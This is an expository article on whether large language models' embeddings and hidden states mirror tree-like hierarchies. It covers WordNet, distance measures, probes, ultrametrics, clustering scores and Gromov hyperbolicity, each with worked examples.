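# Hierarchical and ultrametric structure in the internal representations of large language models

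## Vectors in a language model and the trees they might mirror

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text. Inside the network, text is represented by vectors, which are lists of thousands of numbers. Each vector can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A vector that stands for a token, word, text or concept is called a representation. Much of what texts describe is structured like a tree. For example, owls are birds and birds are animals, a clause is part of a sentence, and a topic belongs to a subject. Researchers studying hierarchical structure in language models ask whether the vectors are arranged in a matching way, so that distances or directions among them follow the tree's branches.

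Whether a language model's vectors mirror a tree depends on the model, which vectors one takes, how one measures distance and what one accepts as a tree. Researchers need a model's internal numbers for this work, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models (those whose developers publish the numbers) of up to about 10 billion parameters. How far this evidence applies to the largest commercial systems is mostly unknown.

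### From a sentence to a prediction

Before a language model processes text such as "An owl is a kind of", a tokenizer, which is software with a fixed vocabulary, cuts it into tokens. These are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Common short words usually take one token, while a name like "Babe Ruth" takes several. Each token has its own row in a large table of numbers. This row is the token's embedding, and it is the same in every sentence. In the model Llemma-7B, the table measures 32,016 tokens by 4,096 dimensions, or about 131 million numbers (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025, *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*).

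The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a step called attention brings information from other positions into each position's vector, a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately, and the model adds the results to the existing vectors. A position's vector after a given layer is its hidden state. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) studied four models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B), each with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. If the owl sentence is six tokens long, such a model produces 33 vectors per token, counting the embedding as layer 0, and 198 in all.

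*Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) distinguishes causal models such as the GPT family, which use only earlier text, from masked models such as BERT, which use the text on both sides of a gap. In a causal model, the hidden state at "owl" cannot reflect the words "is a kind of" that follow it.

At the end of the stack the model turns the last position's state into a prediction. Every token in the vocabulary has a second vector, its unembedding. The model multiplies the final state λ(x) of the context x with the unembedding γ(y) of each candidate token y, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

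P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

If "bird" scores 2 points more than "fish", it is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) and the papers that follow it call λ(x) an "embedding", which can mislead readers. As *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains, the term here means the last layer's output for the last token. This is a final hidden state, not a row of the input table.

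The role of hidden states also changes with depth. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compared states in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and found an early phase in which the context shapes them and a later phase in which they prepare the prediction. When the same token appeared in different contexts, closeness between its states increasingly tracked similarity between the predictions as depth increased, but this relationship broke down between different tokens. The last layer may therefore be a poor place to look for the meaning of "owl", since the state there is used to predict the next word.

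### Three places to look for a tree

One collection has a single vector for each word type in the vocabulary, usually its embedding or unembedding. The tree these vectors might mirror is a taxonomy, and the test is whether "owl" sits under "bird" in some geometric sense. Leaving out context simplifies the analysis but limits the concepts it can cover. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) had to use only nouns that are single tokens for Google's Gemma model and that have only one sense among their candidates. Researchers who want to test whether "Babe Ruth" sits under "baseball player" have to use hidden states instead.

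Another collection consists of the hidden states at the token positions within one text, and the tree they might mirror is syntactic. In "The owl that the children saw flew away", a parse tree links "owl" directly to "flew", though four words separate them. Each sentence has its own tree, so the test is whether words that are close together in the parse tree also have hidden states that are close together.

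The last collection has one vector for each whole input text, often the hidden state at the text's final token. The tree groups topics within subjects, so questions about cells fall under biology, and biology falls under science.

A result for one collection of vectors may not hold for another. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a cloud of points spreads out locally, for all the tokens in a prompt. Shuffling the tokens raised the peak intrinsic dimension in Llama 3 8B, on average over 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens each. Earlier work they cite used only the last token from each of many prompts and found that shuffling lowered the dimension.

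### WordNet is not quite a tree

Most studies of taxonomies need a reference tree to compare the vectors with, and they nearly always use WordNet, a hand-built database of English word senses that began at Princeton in 1985. Its units are synsets, sets of words that share one meaning. "Is a" links connect each synset to its hypernym, the more general term, so "bird" is the hypernym of "owl", and "animal" is above "bird". All nouns lead up to a single root, "entity".

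In a tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent, but WordNet breaks this rule. Koeva and Hristov (2023), in *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, counted 82,114 noun synsets in version 3.0, of which 1,421 (1.7 per cent) have more than one hypernym: 1,387 have two, 30 have three, three have four and one has five. Some of these synsets are near the root. "Person" comes under both "organism" and "causal agent", so every kind of person in the database has at least two routes to the root. Helium is linked to both "noble gas" and "chemical element", although "noble gas" is already a kind of chemical element. In an example from Hristov (2025), in *Large Language Models for Lexical Resource Enhancement*, the potato is a starch, a root vegetable and a solanaceous vegetable (a relative of the tomato).

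Such a structure is called a directed acyclic graph, in which links have a direction and never form a loop, but a node may have several parents. To get a tree, researchers must judge which links to cut. Koeva and Hristov did this by hand. When Hristov later asked four open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters to pick the best hypernym for these synsets, their choices matched the manual ones in 45 to 54 per cent of cases, which is about chance, since nearly every synset offers two options. Nava and Wyart used a mechanical rule, keeping the parents that put each word as deep as possible below the root, and then removed the intermediate nodes that failed their word filter. A mismatch between vectors and "the WordNet tree" can therefore come from the way the links were cut as well as from the model.

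### Distance, whitening and probes

The Euclidean distance between vectors a and b is the straight-line distance, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)². Cosine distance, 1 − (a · b)/(‖a‖‖b‖), depends only on the angle between them. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The two measures can give a vector different nearest neighbours. If "owl" is at (1, 0), "bird" at (3, 0) and "fish" at (1, 1), the owl is nearer to the fish by Euclidean distance (1 against 2) but nearer to the bird by cosine distance (0 against about 0.29). Cosine distance can also violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two steps of about 0.29 add up to less than the direct distance of 1. This matters for definitions of a tree that start from a proper distance, which must satisfy the inequality.

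A deeper difficulty with unembeddings is that the model's predictions do not determine which distance between them is right. Multiplying every unembedding by an invertible matrix A, and every final state by the inverse of A transposed, leaves all the scores unchanged. Adding one fixed vector to all the unembeddings shifts all the scores in a given context equally, and softmax cancels the shift. But multiplying by A can change the distances almost arbitrarily, so two sets of vectors could yield identical predictions while "owl" lies next to "bird" in one and far from it in the other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a general point of this kind about the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions. It concludes that this hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

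Whitening is the usual remedy. One takes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the unembeddings over the whole vocabulary and replaces each vector v by

ṽ = Σ^(−1/2)(v − μ).

After whitening, the cloud of vectors has equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Suppose the original vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. "Owl" and "bird" differ by 5 on the wide axis and 0.1 on the narrow one, while "owl" and "fish" differ by 1 on the wide axis and 2 on the narrow one. "Owl" is closer to "fish" before whitening (2.2 against 5.0) but closer to "bird" afterwards (0.5 against 2.0). This change is useful for studying meaning if the wide axis encodes something like word frequency, but if the narrow axis is mostly noise, whitening gives that noise more weight.

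Whitening is useful because it undoes the arbitrary matrix A, so both equivalent sets of vectors give the same distances. Park and colleagues had a further reason to use it, which is that concepts that can vary independently, such as male or female and English or French, should lie at right angles in whitened coordinates. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) measures how entangled two concepts are by how far the angle between them departs from a right angle. In Gemma 2B, Nava and Wyart reached similar conclusions with and without whitening.

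Researchers can also learn a change of coordinates from labelled examples by training a probe, a small model, often just one matrix, that predicts a given property from representations. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the best-known probe for trees. Hewitt and Manning looked for a linear map after which the squared distance between two words' vectors matches their distance in the parse tree. They found such maps for BERT and for ELMo, another early language model, but not for their baselines. Baselines are essential because, with 4,096 numbers per vector and a few hundred examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so a good fit on the training data means very little.

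### Visible, recoverable, used

"The model represents the taxonomy as a tree" can mean three things, and they take increasing effort to establish.

The tree may be visible in the raw distances between vectors. The owl's vector would then lie closer to the vectors for other birds than to those for fish, and closer to those for fish than to those for daisies, without any learned transformation. In exact versions of the claim, the distances form an ultrametric (in every triangle of points, the two longest sides are equal) or a tree metric (distances equal path lengths along some tree with weighted edges). Checking any of these claims requires access to the vectors. Robinson and colleagues showed that prompting alone can reveal a model's token embeddings up to homeomorphism, a continuous and reversible deformation, but such a deformation need not preserve distances.

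A tree may also be recoverable, meaning that a trained map can get from the vector for "owl" to "bird" and also works on animals left out of the training. Every visible tree is recoverable, by a map that leaves the vectors unchanged, but a recoverable tree may not be visible, because the information may lie in a few directions that contribute little to the overall distance between vectors. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear map to approximate the model's own step from a child, such as a species, to its parent group, and inverts the map to get one direction per parent. It then assigns each child to the parent whose direction has the largest inner product with the child's hidden state, testing on held-out branches of the tree. In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the right parent for 72 per cent of organisms,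 against 55 per cent for a standard linear classifier. In one error, it correctly placed "dolphin" among the cetaceans but then wrongly placed it among the fish.

Finally, the model may use the tree when it computes its output. Testing this requires an intervention, such as subtracting the "bird" direction from the hidden state for "owl", adding the "fish" direction, and checking whether the sentence now continues with "fish". Sakata and colleagues made edits of this form at every layer and counted a success whenever the new parent became more probable than the old one. Their edits made soccer more probable than baseball as Hank Aaron's sport, but failed to make tennis more probable than basketball for LeBron James.

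Recovery scores were poor predictors of editing scores. On the examples that all four models had answered correctly, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.90 for recovering the parents of organisms and 0.65 for changing them, while Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 and 0.12. Qwen's low editing score does not prove that the model makes no use of the taxonomy, since the edits may have used the wrong directions. A high editing score shows that changing a direction can change the output, but not that the model used that direction when processing the unedited sentence.

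### What depends on the answer

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these networks, mostly treats concepts as separate directions that researchers can find and manipulate one at a time. This is harder when one concept is nested inside another, as birds are within animals. A direction fitted to distinguish birds from cars may represent animals in general, and researchers would notice the mistake only if they also compared birds with fish.

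Steering, which means editing hidden states to change a model's behaviour, depends on the geometry more directly. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue that the vector for a narrower concept is the vector for the broader one plus a component at right angles to it. If they are right, an edit can change the subject of a text from a bird to a fish without changing how likely the text is to be about an animal. If the component is not at right angles, the same edit also changes that likelihood.

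Hierarchy among concepts also complicates the use of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A sentence about an owl is also about a bird and an animal. The dictionary can represent this with three features that activate together, or with a single "owl" feature that also encodes "bird" and "animal". In the second case, an analyst who watches only the "animal" feature will miss the owls.

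## Ultrametric distances and dendrograms

The strictest test of whether vectors form a tree uses only the distances between them. An ultrametric is a distance d that satisfies, for any three points x, y and z,

d(x, z) ≤ max(d(x, y), d(y, z)).

This is the strong triangle inequality. The ordinary triangle inequality only requires d(x, z) to be at most the sum of the other two distances, so many short steps can add up to a large distance. In an ultrametric, the two ends of a chain of points are no further apart than the longest single step, however many points the chain contains.

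Suppose that the vectors for four words have these distances (the numbers are invented):

| | hawk | trout | oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| hawk | | 4 | 6 |
| trout | | | 6 |

The distance from owl to hawk is 2, from hawk to trout is 4, and from owl to trout is 4, which satisfies the inequality. The other combinations also satisfy it, so the distances among the four words form an ultrametric.

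### Every triangle is isosceles

If a triangle has sides a ≥ b ≥ c, the ultrametric inequality gives a ≤ max(b, c) = b, so a = b. Every triangle is either equilateral or isosceles with a short base. Conversely, if the two longest sides are equal in every triangle, no side exceeds the larger of the other two. Owl, hawk and trout form a triangle with sides 2, 4 and 4, and the three triangles that include oak have sides 2, 6, 6 or 4, 6, 6.

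If the distance between hawk and trout changes from 4 to 5, their triangle with owl has sides 2, 4 and 5. The gap between its two longest sides, called its triplet violation, is 1, so the distances are no longer ultrametric. The triangles with oak still satisfy the ultrametric condition. The new distances also still form a metric, because 5 is less than 2 + 4 and the ordinary triangle inequality holds.

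### Why dendrograms and ultrametrics are equivalent

A dendrogram is a rooted tree whose leaves are the data points and whose branch points each have a height. For the original four words, owl and hawk join at height 2, trout joins them at 4 and oak at 6. Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, define a dendrogram as a series of partitions of the data points, one for each height t. At height 0, every point is in its own block. As t rises, blocks may merge but never split, and above some height all the points are in a single block. A technical condition ensures that each merger has an exact height.

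A dendrogram defines a distance u(x, y), the lowest height at which x and y share a block. *Order preserving hierarchical agglomerative clustering* (2020) describes this as the minimum height one must climb to travel between two leaves along the tree, and credits the construction to a 1971 book by Jardine and Sibson. To check the strong triangle inequality, let t be the larger of u(x, y) and u(y, z). At height t, x shares a block with y, and y shares a block with z. Since y belongs to only one block at that height, x and z share it too, so u(x, z) is at most t.

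Conversely, given an ultrametric u and a height r, we can put x and y in the same block whenever u(x, y) ≤ r. The blocks form a partition only if this rule is transitive. The strong triangle inequality guarantees that it is, because if u(x, y) and u(y, z) are both at most r, then so is u(x, z). Raising r can only merge blocks. Every point is alone at r = 0, and all points are together at the largest distance, so the partitions form a dendrogram.

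The two constructions are inverses of each other. If we build a dendrogram from u, the lowest height at which x and y share a block is the smallest r with u(x, y) ≤ r, which is u(x, y). If we start from a dendrogram, build its ultrametric, and then build a dendrogram from that, we get the same blocks at every height. Dendrograms and ultrametrics on the same points therefore correspond one-to-one.

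The altered example fails at the step that needs transitivity. At r = 4, owl is within r of both hawk and trout, but hawk and trout are 5 apart, so no partition respects all three distances.

### What rescaling changes

Applying any strictly increasing function f with f(0) = 0 to every distance preserves the strong triangle inequality, because the larger of two numbers remains the larger after f, so f(max(a, b)) = max(f(a), f(b)). For example, squaring the four-word distances gives 4, 16 and 36, and the words merge in the same order but at different heights. The ordinary triangle inequality can fail after such a change. Points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have distances 1, 1 and 2, but the squares are 1, 1 and 4, and 4 is more than 1 + 1.

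For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance. A set of such vectors is therefore ultrametric under both measures or neither, but the size of any violation depends on the measure. Squaring the altered triangle's sides of 2, 4 and 5 gives 4, 16 and 25, which increases the violation from 1 to 9.

### What an ultrametric leaves out

*Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics* (2025) calls the ultrametric condition very restrictive. One reason is that every data point in a dendrogram is a leaf, so a general term cannot lie between its examples. Suppose a model placed "bird" halfway between "owl" and "hawk", at distance 1 from each. The triangle would have sides 1, 1 and 2. Its longest side would exceed the next longest by 1, which violates the ultrametric condition even though the arrangement looks like a small taxonomy. Tree metrics,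 whose defining condition applies to sets of four points, allow this arrangement.

The number of dimensions also limits how many points can be exactly ultrametric. Hattori (2002), in *Special metrics*, reports a theorem by A. J. Lemin and V. A. Lemin that any n + 1 points with ultrametric distances fit exactly into Euclidean space of n dimensions, but never into fewer. Faver, Kochalski and colleagues (2012), in *Roundness properties of ultrametric spaces*, give a short proof that such points always fit and are affinely independent, meaning that none of them lies in the flat space spanned by the others. The four words therefore need three dimensions and can't be drawn to scale on a page. Llemma-7B's embedding table has 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,097 of its 32,016 tokens could be exactly ultrametric under Euclidean distance. The vocabulary as a whole can at best be approximately ultrametric.

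In another respect, the condition is too easy to meet. If all four words were 6 apart, every triangle would be equilateral and the strong triangle inequality would hold exactly. The dendrogram would be a star, with a single branching that joins all the words. *Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics* treats a star tree as a sign that the data has no nested organisation. This matters in practice because random high-dimensional vectors tend to be nearly equidistant.

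### Clustering returns a dendrogram for any data

Researchers usually get their dendrograms from agglomerative clustering. The algorithm starts with every point in its own cluster, merges the two closest clusters, records the distance between them as the height of the merger, and repeats until one cluster remains. The common versions differ in how they measure the distance between clusters B and B′. Single linkage uses the closest pair with one member in each, and complete linkage uses the most distant pair. Average linkage takes the mean over all such pairs:

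ℓ(B, B′) = Σ d(x, x′) / (|B| · |B′|), summed over x in B and x′ in B′.

With the original distances between the four words, all three versions return mergers at 2, 4 and 6. With the altered distances, owl and hawk still merge at 2 and oak still joins at 6, but trout joins at 4 under single linkage, 4.5 under average linkage and 5 under complete linkage. Each output replaces the distances 4 and 5 with a single number, and none shows that the input was not a tree.

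Carlsson and Mémoli give an even simpler example. Three points spaced 1 apart on a line have no natural grouping, yet single, average and complete linkage all return a dendrogram for them. In Carlsson and Mémoli's version of the algorithms, several clusters can merge at once, so all three points merge at height 1. The dendrogram therefore puts the end points at distance 1, although they are 2 apart. The usual software instead breaks ties by the order in which the points are listed, and Carlsson and Mémoli present a set of five points for which complete linkage produces three different dendrograms depending on that order.

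Small changes in the distances can also have a large effect on the dendrogram. If three points lie at 0, 1 and 2.01, average linkage joins the first two at height 1 and adds the third at 1.51. If the middle point moves to 1.01, it joins the third point first, and the height at which the first two are joined jumps from 1 to 1.51. Carlsson and Mémoli prove that single linkage is stable, meaning that a small change in the distances changes the output by at most the same amount, and show that average and complete linkage are not.

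So a dendrogram drawn from a language model's vectors is not evidence that the vectors are hierarchical. Murtagh (2018), in *A Note on Local Ultrametricity in Text*, distinguishes the structure a clustering procedure imposes from structure already in the data. Comparing several procedures gives a rough check on whether the distances are ultrametric. As *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026) points out, all methods that reproduce ultrametric inputs exactly must agree on those inputs. Disagreement between such methods, like the heights 4, 4.5 and 5 for trout, therefore rules out an exact ultrametric, but agreement does not prove that the distances are ultrametric, as the three points on a line show.

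### Counting and measuring violations

The most direct score is the share of triangles in which the longest side exceeds the middle one. It runs from 0 for an ultrametric to 1. The altered example scores 0.25, one triangle out of four. A set of n points has n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triangles, or about 166 million for 1,000 words, so researchers usually work with a random sample. They also need a tolerance, because distances computed from real vectors are almost never exactly equal and nearly every triangle would otherwise count as a violation.

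Measuring the size of each violation requires no cut-off, but the result depends on the units of distance. Dividing each violation by the triangle's longest side removes the units and gives a score between 0 and 0.5, because the ordinary triangle inequality requires the middle side to be at least half as long as the longest. For the altered triangle, the score is 1/5, or 0.2. The average score over all triangles can be the same whether a few have large violations or all have small ones.

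Replacing the distances with their ranks also removes the dependence on units. Lerman's 1981 index does this and measures how far apart the two longest sides of each triangle are in the ranking. In *Ultrametric Model of Mind, II*, Murtagh (2018) objects that the index is 0 for an ultrametric but has no fixed upper limit (the highest values he found were around 0.24), and that high-dimensional coordinates hardly ever produce the exact ties that an equilateral triangle requires.

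Murtagh's own coefficient uses the angles of triangles formed by a sample of triplets, excluding those that lie on a straight line. A triangle passes if its smallest angle is at most 60 degrees and the other two differ by less than 2 degrees. The coefficient is the proportion that pass, from 0 to 1. Every triangle meets the first condition, because its angles add up to 180 degrees and cannot all exceed 60, so only the second condition can exclude a triangle.

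In the original example, owl, hawk and trout form angles of about 29, 75.5 and 75.5 degrees, and the triangle passes. With hawk and trout 5 apart, the angles are about 22, 49 and 108 degrees, and it fails. The coefficient for the four words with this altered distance is 0.75. It would be the same if hawk and trout were 4.1 apart, because the 2-degree limit excludes any distance above about 4.04. Murtagh describes the limit as an arbitrary choice. In *Ultrametric Embedding* (2017), Murtagh adds that the method needs a scalar product to define angles, so data that consist only of dissimilarities must first be embedded in a space that has one.

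Equidistant points get the maximum on all these triangle scores. Murtagh intends this, because he considers equilateral triangles an important case of ultrametricity. Treves, whose 1997 work he cites, called them a "trivial limit" and plotted two ratios for each triangle: shortest side to longest, and middle side to longest. Ultrametric triangles have a second ratio of 1, and only the equilateral ones also have a first ratio of 1. The original owl–hawk–trout triangle is at (0.5, 1) and the altered one at (0.4, 0.8). Someone who wants to know whether vectors form a real hierarchy should look for isosceles triangles like the original one, with a base clearly shorter than the other two sides.

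### Comparing distances with a fitted tree

The remaining scores build an ultrametric from the data and ask how much the distances had to change. The subdominant ultrametric is the largest one that nowhere exceeds the original distances. To find its value for x and y, consider every chain of points from one to the other, note the longest step in each chain, and take the smallest of these numbers:

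u*(x, y) = min over chains of the longest step.

An ultrametric that never exceeds d cannot exceed u* either, because under an ultrametric the ends of a chain are no further apart than its longest step. Carlsson and Mémoli prove that single linkage produces u*. In the altered example, the chain from hawk to owl to trout has steps of 2 and 4, so the u* distance between hawk and trout is 4, which restores the original table.

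Murtagh discusses an index by the physicists Rammal, Toulouse and Virasoro, which adds up the differences d − u* over all pairs and divides by the sum of the distances. The index is 0 for an ultrametric and cannot exceed 1. For the altered words it is 1/29, or 0.03. Its main weakness is chaining. Ten points spaced 1 apart on a line all merge at height 1 under single linkage, although the end points are 9 apart, and the index is 0.73. One stray word between two well-separated groups can likewise lower the height at which they merge, so the score may depend more on a few such points than on the rest.

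One can instead look for the best-fitting ultrametric. In *On Efficient Low Distortion Ultrametric Embedding*, Cohen-Addad, Karthik and Lagarde (2020) study the ultrametric Δ that satisfies d ≤ Δ ≤ α · d for every pair, with the stretch factor α as small as possible. If d is already an ultrametric, α is 1; otherwise α is larger, with no upper limit. For the altered words, the owl–trout distance must rise from 4 to 5 to match hawk–trout, so α is 1.25. Because α depends only on the pair that must be stretched most, one misplaced word can make α large even when the rest of the set is tree-like.

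The cophenetic correlation is simpler to compute. The cophenetic distance between two points is the height at which they merge in a dendrogram, and the cophenetic correlation is the Pearson correlation between these heights and the original distances. For the altered words under average linkage, the distances are 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6 and the heights are 2, 4.5, 4.5, 6, 6, 6, which gives a correlation of about 0.98. Single and complete linkage both give about 0.97.

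The cophenetic correlation can be as high as 0.98 even when every triangle violates the strong triangle inequality. Four points on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 12 are an example. The longest side of each triangle equals the sum of the other two, so every triangle violates the inequality. Average linkage joins the first two points at height 1, the last two at height 2 and the two pairs at height 10.5, which gives a cophenetic correlation of about 0.98.

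Average linkage sets each height to the mean of the distances it replaces, so the squared cophenetic correlation is the share of the variation in distance that the dendrogram accounts for. When two groups are far apart, the gap between them produces most of that variation, so the correlation can be high even if neither group has a tree-like structure inside it.

| Score | Exact ultrametric | Altered four words | Line: 0, 1, 10, 12 | Four equidistant points |
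|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of triangles violated | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest triplet violation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Murtagh's coefficient | 1 | 0.75 | no eligible triangles | 1 |
| Relative gap to subdominant ultrametric | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Cophenetic correlation, average linkage | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | undefined |

None of these scores measures whether the tree is correct. Swapping the labels "hawk" and "oak" in the original table leaves the distances perfectly ultrametric, but the dendrogram then pairs the owl with the oak. Detecting this error requires comparing the dendrogram with a reference tree.

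### Building an ultrametric into a network

Some networks are designed so that all their distances are ultrametric. *v-PuNNs* (N'guessan, 2025) presents van der Put neural networks, which store items as p-adic numbers. For a prime number p, the p-adic distance between two whole numbers is p^(−k), where k is how many times p divides their difference. Two numbers are close if a high power of p divides their difference, even if that difference is large in the usual sense.

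We can turn a taxonomy into such numbers by numbering the branches at each node and writing each path from the root as a series of digits. In this example, the first digit separates animals (0) from plants (1), the second birds from fish, and the third owls from hawks. Owl is then 000, hawk 001, trout 010 and oak 100. With p = 3, the first digit is multiplied by 1, the second by 3 and the third by 9, so owl is 0, hawk is 9, trout is 3 and oak is 1. The difference between owl and hawk is 9, which is divisible by 3 twice, so their distance is 1/9. Trout is 1/3 from both birds, and oak is 1 from all three animals. These are the original distances of 2, 4 and 6 on another scale.

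The strong triangle inequality holds because if x and y share their first j digits, and y and z share their first k, then x and z share at least the smaller of j and k. In a v-PuNN, each basic unit responds to all the numbers that begin with a given sequence of digits, and these numbers correspond to one subtree of the taxonomy.

N'guessan trained these networks on 52,427 WordNet nouns at the ends of branches, with p = 409 because the widest node has 408 children. The best version reached 99.96 per cent leaf accuracy, and N'guessan reports zero triangle violations. The lack of violations is not evidence that the network learned the taxonomy, since any assignment of digits to nouns, even a random one, has none. A faster training method got the finest digit right every time but the top-level digit only 37.4 per cent of the time, and the distances between its codes are still ultrametric.

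N'guessan also compared the p-adic distances with the depth of the items' closest common ancestor. The rank correlation was −0.94 for WordNet and −0.96 for a taxonomy of 12,205 mammals (negative because a deeper common ancestor means a smaller distance). This test compares the output with codes that N'guessan derived from the tree in advance, so it cannot show that a tree emerged from the data. The method also requires every node to have a single parent, which means removing WordNet's extra hypernym links before training.

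The architecture of an ordinary language model does not force the distances between hidden states or embeddings to be ultrametric. A low rate of ultrametric violations would therefore be evidence that training produced this structure, provided that the rate was lower than chance and did not come from near-equal distances. N'guessan lists the use of p-adic codes inside language models as unexplored.

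## Tree metrics and Gromov hyperbolicity

A tree metric is a distance equal to path length on some tree whose edges have lengths. Data points can sit at the tree's forks as well as at the ends of its branches, so a tree metric, unlike an ultrametric, can place "bird" halfway between "owl" and "hawk".

Every ultrametric is a tree metric, because its dendrogram gives the same distances when each edge's length is half the difference in height between its two ends. The path between two leaves that merge at height u then goes up u/2 and down u/2, so its length is u. All the leaves of such a tree are equally far from the root (Chien, Tabaghi and Milenkovic, 2022, *HyperAid*). In a general tree, the branches can have any length, so the leaves can be at different distances from the root.

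The tree may need nodes that are not data points. Sonthalia and Gilbert (2020), in *Tree! I am no Tree! I am a Low Dimensional Hyperbolic Embedding*, show that any three points x, y and z fit exactly on a tree with an added middle node r, at distance ½(d(x, y) + d(x, z) − d(y, z)) from x and at the corresponding distances from y and z. For the altered triangle of the previous section, with sides of 2 (owl–hawk), 4 (owl–trout) and 5 (hawk–trout), r lies 0.5 from owl, 1.5 from hawk and 3.5 from trout. Since any three points fit a tree, a test for tree metrics has to use four points at a time.

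### The four-point condition

There are three ways to split four points into two pairs, and each split gives a sum of the distances within the two pairs. A distance is a tree metric exactly when, for every four points, the two largest of these three sums are equal. Houedry, Martin-Baillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity*, credit this four-point condition to Peter Buneman's 1971 work.

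A tree that connects four points has a middle edge, possibly of length 0, with two points on each side. If we pair the points that share a side, the sum of the two distances counts each of the four outer edges once. The sums for the other two pairings also count each outer edge once, but they count the middle edge twice. These two sums are therefore equal, as the four-point condition requires, and they exceed the first by twice the length of the middle edge. The original four words have sums of 8, 10 and 10, so the middle edge, which separates the two birds from trout and oak, has length 1.

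Points on a line also satisfy the four-point condition. For the points 0, 1, 10 and 12, the three sums of distances are 3, 21 and 21, so the two largest are equal, even though every triangle violates the ultrametric inequality. Their tree is a single path. Four equidistant points have three equal sums, and their tree is a star. A set of vectors can therefore satisfy the four-point condition exactly without containing any nested groups.

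### Two definitions of δ

Distances between vectors from real models rarely satisfy the four-point condition exactly, so researchers measure how far they are from satisfying it. For four points, δ is half the difference between the two largest of the three distance sums. For a whole set of points, the Gromov hyperbolicity δ is the largest of these values over all sets of four. In the altered example, where hawk and trout are 5 apart, the sums are 8, 10 and 11, so δ is 0.5.

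Many papers use a different formula, based on the Gromov product of x and y as seen from a base point w:

(x|y)_w = ½(d(x, w) + d(y, w) − d(x, y)).

On a tree, this is the length of the path that the routes from w to x and from w to y share before they part. Among three points seen from w, the two smallest products are equal on a tree, because one of the points branches off first and shares the same stretch with both of the others. In general, δ is the smallest number for which

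(x|z)_w ≥ min((x|y)_w, (y|z)_w) − δ

holds for all choices of the four points. With oak as the base point, the products are 5 for owl and hawk, 4 for owl and trout, and 3.5 for hawk and trout. The two smallest differ by 0.5, the same δ as before.

Let T be the sum of the distances from w to x, y and z. Then (x|y)_w is half of T minus half of the sum d(x, y) + d(z, w), so the two smallest products correspond to the two largest sums, which is why the two definitions agree. *Computing the Gromov hyperbolicity of a discrete metric space* (2012) gives both definitions and states that δ is the maximum over all base points. Checking only one base point may therefore give a value that is too low.

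### Dividing by the diameter

δ has the units of the distances, so doubling all the vectors doubles it. The corners of a square with side s have two sums of 2s and one of 2√2·s, which makes δ equal to (√2 − 1)s, or about 0.41s. As *Learning phylogenetic trees as hyperbolic point configurations* (2021) points out, ever larger squares push δ beyond any limit, so no single δ works for the whole Euclidean plane. By contrast, hyperbolic space, a negatively curved space in which the area of a disc grows exponentially with its radius, has a finite δ. Any finite set of points has a finite δ too, but *Characterizing Hyperbolicity in Graphs* (2026) argues that in this case δ depends mainly on the diameter, the largest distance in the set, and not on the geometry.

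The usual remedy is to divide δ by the diameter, which gives the relative hyperbolicity, δ_rel. For the altered words, δ_rel is 0.5/6, or about 0.083. Whether that is low depends on the largest value δ_rel can take.

Let L ≥ M ≥ S be the three sums and D the diameter, and suppose L = d(w, x) + d(y, z). By the triangle inequality, d(w, x) is at most the length of the path from w to x through y, and at most that of the path through z. Similarly, d(y, z) is at most the length of the path from y to z through w or through x. Adding these four inequalities and halving gives L ≤ M + S ≤ 2M, so the gap L − M is at most L/2. Since L is the sum of two distances, it is at most 2D, so the gap is at most D and δ_rel is at most 0.5. Four points evenly spaced around a loop reach this bound when distance is measured along the loop. If neighbouring points are 1 apart, opposite points are 2 apart and the sums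 are 2, 2 and 4, so δ is 1 and the diameter is 2.

Euclidean distances have a lower ceiling because they also satisfy two further inequalities, which *The Quasi-hyperbolicity Constant of a Metric Space* (2019) uses to derive a constant of √2 for Euclidean space. Write p and q for the two distances in L, a and c for those in M, and b and e for those in S. Ptolemy's inequality states that pq ≤ ac + be, and the quadrilateral inequality that p² + q² ≤ a² + c² + b² + e². Adding twice the first to the second gives

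L² ≤ M² + S² ≤ 2M².

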